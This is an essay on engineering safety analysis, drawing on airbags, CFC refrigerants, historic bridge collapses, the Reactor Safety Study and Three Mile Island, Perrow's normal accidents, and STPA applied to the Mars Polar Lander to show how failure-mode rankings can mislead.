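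The suppression system may have caused the explosion, since flames might have burned off some of the gas as it came out. DNV GL found that the system could not stop thermal runaway, but did not conclude that the container would have been safer without it. Without the system, a fire might have spread to other racks. Such systems are also good at stopping ordinary electrical fires, and this one could have put out such a fire before it heated any cells.

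A better comparison is with a container that has both fire suppression and ventilation, although the two can work against each other. Fans that remove flammable gas also remove the suppression agent, and a container sealed tightly enough to hold the agent also holds the gas. NFPA 855, the US fire-safety standard for these installations, calls for explosion control, which can be panels that release the blast or ventilation that keeps the gas concentration too low to burn. Designers therefore have to consider fire and explosion together instead of approving the suppression and ventilation systems separately.

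### Airbags

Almost every safeguard adds a failure mode. Removing a safeguard makes sense only if it causes more harm than it prevents, compared with the best available alternative. McMicken is too small a case for this comparison, but airbags have been in millions of crashes, which is enough to make it.

A frontal airbag has to inflate within about a twentieth of a second, before the person reaches the steering wheel or dashboard. The force of the bag can kill someone who is too close when it inflates. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), frontal airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most of the victims were children, including infants in rear-facing seats, which put the baby's head next to the bag.

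NHTSA also estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States from 1987 to 2017. That is about 170 for each recorded death caused by an airbag, although the two figures cover different years. Investigators counted the deaths case by case and could have missed some, while the estimate of lives saved is based on how often people die in similar crashes with and without airbags. That estimate already accounts for adults killed by airbags, since they are among the deaths in cars with airbags. But it covers only people aged 13 and over, so it leaves out most of the people airbags killed. Subtracting all 290 recorded deaths would still leave more than 50,000 lives saved.

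Early passenger airbags probably did young children more harm than good. Braver, Ferguson and colleagues (1997) found in *Reductions in Deaths in Frontal Crashes Among Right Front Passengers in Vehicles Equipped With Passenger Air Bags* that front passengers as a whole were 18% less likely to die in a frontal crash if they had an airbag, but children under 10 were 34% more likely to die. The increase among children doesn't show in the overall figure because most front passengers are adults.

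The regulators' test was part of the reason. Manufacturers had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash into a barrier at up to 30 miles an hour, and a bag powerful enough to do that could kill a small child sitting close to it. In 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers install less powerful bags, and in 2000 it issued rules that added tests with dummies representing a small woman, children and infants. Safety campaigns also told parents to put children in the back seat. Nearly 90% of the 290 deaths were in vehicles made before the 1998 model year.

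These changes kept most of the benefit for adults while removing much of the danger to children. Someone who counted only the total would have seen that airbags were worth having but missed the need to redesign them. The harm to children, considered alone, would have been a reason to remove passenger airbags altogether, and more adults would then have died.

The Takata recalls involved a different failure mode. Over the years, heat and moisture damaged the propellant in some of Takata's inflators, so that they could burst and throw metal fragments at people in the car. These ruptures have killed at least 28 people in the United States. In the earlier airbag deaths, the bag had generally inflated as designed, so a more reliable inflator would not have prevented them.

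### Refrigerants

In the 1920s, household refrigerators commonly used sulfur dioxide, ammonia or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, and the last two can also burn. *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators* (Kegel, McNally and Pope, 1929) described people in Chicago who had fallen ill or died after leaks at home.

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found a replacement in 1928, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) later called Freon. It did not burn and had very low toxicity. Midgley demonstrated both to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle.

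An engineer filling in a modern worksheet would have correctly ranked a refrigerant leak as much less severe for the household with a CFC than with methyl chloride. A methyl chloride leak is a Category I failure mode because it can kill someone in the kitchen. A CFC leak stops the fridge from cooling and spoils the food, so it is Category III or IV.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified the other effect 44 years after the demonstration, in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down in the lower atmosphere. They eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone:

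$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms plants. The stability that made CFCs safe in the kitchen also allowed them to reach the ozone layer.

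Nobody analysing one appliance had a category for this harm, and adding one would not have been enough to find it. MIL-STD-882E, for example, includes irreversible environmental damage in its worst severity class. But a fridge contains perhaps 200 grams of refrigerant, and in 1974 the world's manufacturers produced about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs, so one fridge's leak would be about one part in four billion of that year's production. The analyst of each fridge could reasonably have rated its environmental effect as negligible. Someone had to analyse all CFC products together as one system to find the harm.

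Whether CFCs did more good than harm depends on the product. In refrigerators they replaced gases that had killed people. But in the 1970s a large share went into spray cans, where manufacturers could often use another propellant or a hand pump. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when refrigerators still had no equally convenient substitute for CFCs. The answer also depends on the date of the assessment. By 1960 CFCs had prevented poisonings, and nobody knew of any damage. However, CFC-12, the usual kind in refrigerators, stays in the atmosphere for about a century, so much of the harm from a leak comes long after the refrigerator is gone.

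Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?*, simulated continued growth in CFC use and found that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Preventing any plausible number of household poisonings would not justify that loss. CFCs should also be compared with the alternatives that chemists and manufacturers found later, not only with the gases of the 1920s.

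The first common substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, do not contain chlorine but are strong greenhouse gases. Many new household refrigerators now use isobutane, which does very little damage to the climate or the ozone layer but can burn. Manufacturers limit the danger by using a small amount, usually no more than 150 grams. Isobutane needs a concentration of about 43 grams per cubic metre to catch fire. If 150 grams leaked and mixed evenly into a kitchen of 20 cubic metres, the concentration would be

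$$\frac{150}{20} = 7.5 \text{ grams per cubic metre}$$

or about a sixth of that level. The gas is heavier than air and may not mix evenly, so designers also have to keep sparks away from places where it could collect, such as the inside of the cabinet.

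## Failure modes that designers ranked second and that proved worse

A CFC leak from one refrigerator was negligible, but leaks from all the world's CFC products together were serious. Size can also change how failure modes rank within a single structure. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published *Structural accidents and their causes*, a study of 143 accidents. They noticed that in several famous collapses of metal bridges, a certain factor had been "of secondary importance with regard to stability or strength" in early bridges of the same type (quoted in Brady 2013, *The 30 year failure cycle*). When engineers built a larger one, that factor became decisive and the bridge fell.

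### How size changes the ranking

A beam can break because it bends too far, or it can twist and buckle sideways. Suppose that engineers use the same iron beam for longer and longer spans, with the same load on every foot. The bending force in the middle grows with the square of the span, and a longer beam also twists more easily. In the simplest theory, the loads per foot that would break or buckle a beam of length *L* are

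$$w_{\text{break}} \propto \frac{1}{L^2}, \qquad w_{\text{buckle}} \propto \frac{1}{L^3}$$

The numbers below are illustrative. They show how many times its actual load the beam could carry before failing in each way.

| Span | Before breaking | Before buckling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 feet | 15 | 40 |
| 60 feet | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95 feet | 1.5 | 1.26 |

An engineer can ignore buckling at 30 feet, because the beam would break long before it buckled, but at 95 feet it buckles first. An engineer who still checks only for breaking will calculate a margin of 1.5, when the real one is 1.26.

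### Five bridges

| Bridge | What the designers calculated | What they neglected | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Bending strength of cast-iron girders | Twisting, and the squeeze from the girders' own tie rods | A girder buckled under a train |
| Tay, 1879 | The weight of the bridge and its trains | Most of the sideways force of the wind | The bracing gave way in a storm |
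| Quebec, 1907 | Forces in each member, from too low an estimate of the bridge's weight | Buckling in compression members of unusual size | Compression members buckled during construction |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Weight, traffic and a steady wind | Movement that wind could build up in a light, flexible deck | The deck swung until it broke |
| Milford Haven, 1970 | Strength of thin steel plates | Slight bends in the plates and stresses left by welding | Plates buckled during construction |

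Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee had a span of about 95 feet. Foundries then rarely cast beams longer than 30 feet, so he made each girder from several castings joined end to end. Cast iron is weak in tension, so he made the bottom flange of each girder larger than the top one in a ratio of 16 to 3, according to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*. This resisted bending efficiently but left only a thin top flange to resist buckling. Wrought-iron ties, which engineers thought provided reserve strength, pulled on the girders off-centre and made buckling more likely. In May 1847 workers spread five inches of ballast on the deck, partly to protect the timber from locomotive sparks. The bridge collapsed under the next train and five people died. The engineer Henry Petroski notes in *American Scientist* (2004) that the government's inspector had disliked this type of girder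 but had passed the bridge because so many others seemed to be working.

The Tay Bridge in Scotland fits the pattern less well. It was the longest bridge in the world, but none of its spans went beyond what engineers had already built. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have faced on the night it fell with a train carrying 75 passengers. A later study of photographs of the wreckage found many broken lugs, the small projections that held the tie bars, and suggested that passing trains had shaken the structure loose over time. The head of the inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained", which is a simpler explanation than a neglected factor that grew with size.

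At Quebec, the consulting engineer Theodore Cooper lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet in 1900. This made it the longest cantilever bridge in the world, a type in which arms reach out from the piers towards the middle. If every dimension of a bridge grows by an eighth, its weight grows by 42% but the cross-section of each member by only 27%. The stress from the bridge's own weight therefore rises by

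$$\frac{1.125^3}{1.125^2} = 1.125$$

or 12.5%. The designers did not recalculate the weight after lengthening the span. When the unfinished bridge collapsed on 29 August 1907, 86 workers were on it and 11 survived. Management was also to blame. Cooper directed the project from New York and never visited the site during construction.

Early suspension bridge designers worried most about wind, because it had wrecked several bridges since 1818. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, used stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to hold the deck still. These worked so well that later engineers stopped thinking about wind. Because it now ranked so low as a failure mode, they gradually left out the trusses and stays. By the late 1930s several new decks were moving in the wind, from small ripples on the Golden Gate Bridge to potentially destructive swings on the Thousand Islands Bridge. Leon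 Moisseiff nevertheless gave the Tacoma Narrows Bridge a span 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge. A wind of 42 miles an hour destroyed it four months after it opened.

The bridge at Milford Haven in Wales was a steel box girder, a hollow beam made of thin plates. A slightly bent plate buckles under less compression than a flat one, and welding leaves stresses that weaken it further. Firth, in *Learning from history*, counts four deaths in the bridge's 1970 collapse, 35 at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne later that year, and 12 near Koblenz in 1971. A British committee of inquiry under Alec Merrison then recommended that independent engineers check both the design of a bridge and the contractor's plan for erecting it.

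Sibly and Walker blamed the bridge failures on "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", which the accepted design methods did not cover. They did not think the designers had made the bridges weaker than those methods required.

### Petroski's 30-year cycle

The five collapses came at intervals of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker called this "a point for discussion" and accepted that it might be a coincidence. They suggested that 30 years might be long enough for communication to break down between one generation of engineers and the next, so that people forgot why the old design rules worked and where they stopped working.

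In a 1993 column, Petroski used the interval to predict a dramatic bridge failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which cables run straight from the towers to the deck. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* summarised the prediction as a major cable-stayed bridge failing "catastrophically". Cable-stayed bridges were a concern because they were becoming longer and more slender, and their cables vibrated in unexpected ways. On China's Dongting Lake Bridge, the cables swung by as much as four feet. Engineers fitted dampers, and no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically when Petroski returned to the subject in 2004.

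Petroski counted two footbridges instead. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after opening in June 2000. People walking push a bridge left with one foot and right with the other, so the sideways push repeats half as often as the footsteps. This had not mattered on earlier footbridges, and designers left it out of the loads. The two new bridges had a natural sideways frequency close to that of the push. Once the deck began to sway, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed it further. The builders in Paris had tested their bridge with 150 people dancing to a beat, and it still swayed when it opened. Engineers had earlier warnings, because crowds had swung road bridges sideways in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987.

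The footbridges are good evidence for the mechanism that Sibly and Walker had inferred from other cases. They are poor evidence for Petroski's forecast that a cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically, because one was a suspension bridge and the other an arch, and both reopened after engineers stopped the swaying.

How much a successful forecast proves depends on how many events could have counted. Suppose that qualifying failures happen at random, once in 30 years on average. The chance of at least one in the seven years from 1997 to 2003 is then

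$$1 - e^{-7/30} \approx 0.21$$

If the definition of failure is loose enough to admit one every ten years, the chance of a correct prediction rises to 50%, and a correct prediction means very little. Petroski's definition was loose. A 2006 article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) suggested that the Millennium Bridge's closure might be the expected failure, or that the expected failure might be late.

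The 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which killed 13 people, caused the same difficulty. Brady reports that Petroski left it out of the series because the cause was undersized gusset plates (the steel plates that join the beams), not a new type of behaviour. But *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* (Grayson, 2007) linked the collapse to Petroski's theory the next day, and Utne's *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough* used it to illustrate the cycle.

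The choice of the original five is also open to question. The Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia fell in 1967 after a small flaw in one steel bar grew into a crack over four decades. The collapse killed 46 people, more than ten times as many as Milford Haven. There are reasons to exclude it, but a different reasonable selection from the 143 accidents could have produced a less regular series.

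Forgetting might explain why one type of bridge fails about 30 years after engineers master it, but the cycle is the time between failures of different types, in different countries. The best defence of the cycle is that each disaster may lead engineers to adopt a new type, which fails about 30 years later. After the Tay collapse, British engineers chose a massive cantilever for the Firth of Forth, and its success encouraged the builders at Quebec. After Quebec, engineers preferred suspension bridges for the longest spans. It is harder to see how Tacoma Narrows led to Milford Haven, or how box girders led to footbridges.

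Choosing cases after the fact weakens the evidence for the mechanism much less. Engineers can examine each bridge, calculate the load at which a girder would have buckled, or test a model of a deck in a wind tunnel. One well-documented collapse is enough to show that a neglected factor can become decisive. But the cases can't show how often this happens. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* cites a study in which 53% of bridge failures had hydraulic causes, such as floods, so most collapses probably have nothing to do with designers stretching an accepted method too far.

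Nobody seems to have tested the cycle statistically since. A fair test would need a rule, written in advance, for which failures count. Petroski named 2030 as the next date, and according to Brady he still considered cable-stayed bridges the most likely to fail next. One such bridge, the Morandi Bridge in Genoa, collapsed in 2018 and killed 43 people. That was 18 years after the first forecast date, 2000, and 12 years before the second. Court-appointed experts blamed corrosion, which was not a new type of behaviour.

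### Reactors and the large broken pipe

Nuclear regulators got a better test, because analysts ranked reactor accidents before one of them happened.

A reactor can melt even after it shuts down. Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments, which go on decaying and giving off heat once the chain reaction has stopped. A common approximation for this decay heat, as a share of the reactor's earlier power, is

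$$\frac{P}{P_0} \approx 0.062\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

where *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. A reactor that has run for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 180 megawatts one second after shutdown, 30 after an hour and 13 after a day. Thirty megawatts can boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second. If operators can't replace the water, the fuel eventually heats up to its melting point of about 5,000°F.

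The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made designers show that a plant could cope with a list of "design-basis accidents", most prominently the sudden break of a large cooling-water pipe. Thomas Wellock, historian of the AEC's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) how this accident came to absorb so much attention. A 1957 AEC study had estimated that a sudden loss of coolant could kill 3,400 people if emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. In 1966 the AEC's advisers realised that in the new, larger reactors a molten core might break through the containment, so a failure of emergency cooling could cause the containment to fail too. The AEC decided to make emergency cooling so reliable that the core would not melt, and moved its research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of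 emergency cooling.

General Electric, which built reactors, argued at the time that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident. The company had a commercial motive, since it also wanted looser requirements for containment buildings, but it was right about the small mishaps.

A plant that can survive the largest break may not survive a smaller one, as Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400*. After a large break, the pressure in the reactor drops quickly, and pumps that deliver a lot of water at low pressure can keep the core covered. After a small break, the pressure stays high, so operators need different pumps, which deliver less water but at high pressure. They may also have to work out that there is a leak.

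### What the Reactor Safety Study found

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability of a major accident. The AEC hoped the study would reassure the public. In 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. His team of about 60 people spent three years and about $4 million on the study, which the NRC published in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant.

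His team's draft of August 1974 put the probability of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times higher than the one in a million that regulators were used to. With 100 reactors operating, that would mean about a 1 in 170 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country each year. The final report put the probability per reactor at about 1 in 20,000 per year. The team also found that most meltdowns would do much less harm than people had feared.

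According to Wellock, the main contributors to the risk were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. The NRC's study also examined transients, which are upsets such as a loss of outside power that require the reactor to shut down. Large pipe breaks contributed less to the risk than people had thought, though they were at least as severe as small ones, since either could melt the core. The AEC had ranked this severe and easily imagined accident first without knowing how often it or the alternatives would happen.

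Critics attacked the study's numbers, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. The study's executive summary gave a margin of error of a factor of five either way, so an estimate of 1 in 20,000 could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000, and the reviewers thought the true range was wider.

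They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged more than 1,600 cables in 1975, including 628 important to safety. But the study also did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry, which made its estimates too pessimistic.

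Lewis and colleagues trusted the order of the accidents more than the probabilities. This is reasonable if an error affects every estimate in the same way. For example, if all pumps fail three times as often as the analysts assumed, every accident that depends on one pump failure becomes three times as likely, and the order stays the same. An error about human behaviour could still change the order. The reviewers nevertheless criticised the NRC for giving too little priority to transients, small leaks and human error in both its research and its regulation, three years after the study had identified them.

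In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Wellock writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the method was dead "for two months" afterward.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers had accidentally stopped them, according to E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate*. This was a transient, and the reactor shut down automatically, as it should have. The backup pumps should then have supplied water, but an earlier maintenance mistake prevented it. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open.

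Cooling water escaped through the valve, causing a small loss-of-coolant accident even though no pipe had broken. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. Bartel says that an operator misread a meter and that the operators turned off pumps they needed. As the pressure fell, the remaining water began to boil, and steam made the main coolant pumps vibrate. A little more than an hour after the first pumps stopped, the operators began shutting down the main coolant pumps. Decay heat then melted part of the core.

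In the worksheet for the workshop's air tank, a relief valve that sticks open ranked well below one that sticks shut. At Three Mile Island, sticking open was the dangerous failure, because it let out the water that cooled the reactor core.

The accident released little radiation and had negligible effects on health. The molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and the containment held. The sociologist Charles Perrow later blamed the plant's complexity more than any single failure.

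Rasmussen's team had not predicted this exact accident. They had studied a pressurised-water reactor from a different manufacturer and had not identified a sequence in which operators turned off pumps because of a misread meter. Broad categories such as "human error" would also match many possible accidents. This was still a much better prediction than the bridge cycle, because the team had named the categories and ranked them above large breaks before the accident, and nobody had to change the definition afterwards. Official inquiries after the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and the NRC and the industry began studying human error in much more detail.

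### Why work on the worst failure changes the ranking

In both histories, engineers and regulators spent most of their attention and money on the failure they had ranked first. Success against it made the others relatively more important. Suppose that a type of reactor starts with these risks, in expected core melts per million years of operation:

| | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
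| Large pipe breaks | 80 | 4 |
| Small leaks, transients and human error | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 24 |
| Share of the lower-ranked failures | 20% | 83% |

The original ranking was correct in this example, and the work removed three-quarters of the risk. Continuing to use the ranking afterwards would be a mistake, because halving the remaining risk from large breaks would prevent 2 core melts per million years, compared with 10 from halving the rest of the risk.

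Unlike in the reactor example, the lower-ranked failures became more likely in bridges, because engineers who could calculate the main loads more accurately removed material that those loads did not require. Some of that material had been protecting the bridges against other hazards. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. It was strong enough for the traffic but too light and flexible for the wind, and the engineers who rebuilt the bridge went back to stiffening trusses.

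## Accidents in which no part fails

Charles Perrow blamed the accident at Three Mile Island mainly on the plant's complexity. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that in some kinds of system, small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw. An analyst who ranked those failures one at a time might put each near the bottom of the list.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow blamed interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its processes run quickly and in a fixed order, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it.

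Perrow gives the example of the oil tanker Dauntless Colocotronis (extracted in How We Learn Reading Room's *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, 2022). The tanker scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later, a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions, and gave up on that part of the ship because they thought the oil was still producing explosive gas. The explosions were actually three "empty" gas cylinders behind the door bursting in the heat.

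Perrow treated both properties as matters of degree, and classified whole industries by them:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly simple interactions | Most manufacturing, post offices | Dams |
| Many complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear plants |

Perrow called accidents "normal" in systems like those in the bottom right cell, meaning that they are inevitable, not that they are common. He wrote that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once".

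Perrow also thought that the usual remedy, adding backups, makes a system more complex. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

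Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because besides adding backups, engineers can replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary complexity or loosen the coupling. Perrow himself described gunpowder works in nineteenth-century Delaware that had flimsy walls facing the river, so that an explosion would blow out over the water and spare the neighbouring sheds.

### Perrow's severity scheme

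Perrow graded events by how much of a system they damage, and he divided systems into four levels. In a nuclear plant, a valve is a part, a steam generator is a unit, the secondary cooling system is a subsystem, and the plant is the system. Damage that stays within a part or a unit is an incident. Damage to a subsystem or to the whole system is an accident if it stops the system's output or forces operators to stop it.

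Perrow also classified victims by their distance from the system, regardless of how many were harmed. CAIDA's *normal accidents (perrow 1999)* lists the four classes, from most to least involved, as operators, users such as passengers, outsiders, and people in the future, including the unborn.

Perrow's levels give very different results from the military's categories. A machine that kills its operator while the rest of the factory keeps running has caused only an incident, although MIL-STD-1629A would put the failure in its worst class. An accident, on the other hand, may have no victims. In 1980 an oil rig drilled into a salt mine under Lake Peigneur in Louisiana. The lake drained in seven hours without killing anyone, according to an encyclopedia entry also titled *Normal Accidents*. Perrow's levels are useful for studying how failures spread, but an engineer who wants to save lives also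 needs the classes of victim and the number of people in each.

Perrow also divided accidents into two kinds by whether designers had anticipated the sequence of events. In a component failure accident, one or more failures cause damage in a way that the designers could expect. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that they did not expect. The DC-10 crash near Paris was a component failure accident by this test, because Convair's engineers had written down the sequence five years earlier. System accidents are not necessarily severe. Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example of one, had negligible effects on health, whereas the DC-10 crash killed 346 people.

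### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control looked complex and tightly coupled but had few serious accidents. Perrow had argued that no organisation could manage both properties, because tight coupling requires central control while complexity requires people on the spot to improvise. According to the Berkeley group, these "high-reliability organisations" combine central control with improvisation. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that they set goals and culture centrally but let the people closest to a problem make the decisions.

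Dulac and colleagues doubt that the examples contradict Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is time to correct a mistake before it does harm. Perrow would expect such a loosely coupled system to be safe. The researchers also observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little harm. The Space Shuttle was a harder case, and Dulac and colleagues report that it flew with waivers for over 3,000 of its roughly 4,000 Criticality 1 and 1R components.

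The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of US nuclear weapons. No weapon had gone off by accident, which looked like strong evidence for high reliability, but Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives, including some that safeguards had helped cause. For example, the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so the crew could report whether a sudden silence from the base meant an attack. In January 1968, the bomber on this patrol caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar station, commanders would have lost the radar and the aircraft watching it at once, which could have looked like the start of a war.

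La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never claimed that good organisations could prevent every accident. A close call is also ambiguous evidence, because it shows that something went wrong and that something stopped it. Sagan's cases still show that a clean record can hide a lot of luck, especially when a single accident would be catastrophic.

Part of the dispute is about time. Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues, trying to reconcile the theories, pointed out that the inevitability of an accident may not matter in practice. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident each year, an accident is certain in the very long run, but the chance of one in a 40-year working life is only about 0.4%. Perrow's theory gives no such figure, so analysts can use it to identify suspect kinds of system but not to rank two nuclear plants.

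### The Mars Polar Lander

Perrow's accidents still begin with failures, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can also happen while every part meets its specification. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks could remove the cars.

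NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way on 3 December 1999. The lander used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them off at touchdown. Sensors on the legs detected the touchdown, but they could also produce a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. The software had already started reading the sensors by then, to spread out the processor's work, and it stored the signal. When it began to act on the sensor data at 40 metres, it shut off the engines. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second, and Mars's gravity is 3.7 metres per second squared, so it would have hit the ground at

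$$\sqrt{13^2 + 2 \times 3.7 \times 40} \approx 22 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about nine times its intended landing speed.

The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its software mistook a false signal, produced when the legs unfolded, for touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The sensors and engines worked as their designers expected, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the false signal. NASA's review board could only call the early shutdown the most probable cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

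One could also reasonably say that the software failed, since any programmer who knew about the signal would have cleared it before the final descent. The older methods cover this case too. In the *Fault Tree Handbook*, an engine that shuts down correctly on a false signal has a command fault, like the relay or the drawbridge. Leveson's stronger point is that, in practice, an analyst who goes through a list of parts and asks how each could break is unlikely to find a problem that exists only in the timing between a leg, a sensor and a program.

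### STPA, step by step

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps, which an analyst could have applied to the lander as follows.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as the loss of the lander, and then the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the lander reaches the surface too fast for its legs. The corresponding safety constraint is that it must slow to a safe speed before touchdown.
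2. **The control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The software sends commands to the engines, and the radar and leg sensors send back information. The software also holds a "process model", its stored record of the lander's state, such as whether it has landed. Engineers on Earth belong in the diagram too.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe, as in the table below.
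4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. The engines might stop too soon because a fuel valve fails, or because the process model wrongly records a landing. The second possibility leads to the question of what else could trigger the leg sensors.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the command to fire the descent engines |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The engines never start |
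| Given when it is unsafe | The engines fire before the lander has separated from its parachute |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engines start too late to slow the lander |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The engines stop at 40 metres, or keep firing on the ground and tip the lander over |

The example benefits from hindsight. An analyst in 1998 would still have had to think of the legs unfolding as a possible cause, but the fourth row would at least have made them ask why the engines might stop early.

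Stakeholders can rank the losses. An aircraft example from INCOSE, the systems engineers' association, ranks death or serious injury first and reduced profit last. A hazard can then take the rank of the worst loss it could cause. But STPA does not estimate probabilities, because Leveson thinks that software and people do not fail at random the way worn parts do. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) notes that STPA also has no step for prioritizing hazards.

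This is a serious gap for anyone with a limited budget. Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system and added severity labels themselves. They labeled 15 of the 22 hazards catastrophic, so the labels would not have helped an engineer decide where to start. They also rated a missing collision warning as negligible because the automatic brakes should still prevent a crash. The Department of Defense's rule for safety devices is meant to prevent this reasoning, since the warning matters most when the brakes do not work.

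### Comparisons with FMEA

Leveson and Thomas say that in many evaluations, analysts using STPA found everything that the older methods found and much more, at lower cost. Leveson's group carried out several of these evaluations. Two studies by other researchers had more mixed results.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The researchers counted the software safety requirements in the nine resulting reports, not the hazards.

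| Average | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The students listed more requirements with STPA than with FMEA. They took longer with STPA but still found slightly more per minute. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests that they measure how much of the combined output came from each method. They don't show what proportion of the important requirements each group found. Nine reports by students with little experience are also weak evidence about how professionals would perform.

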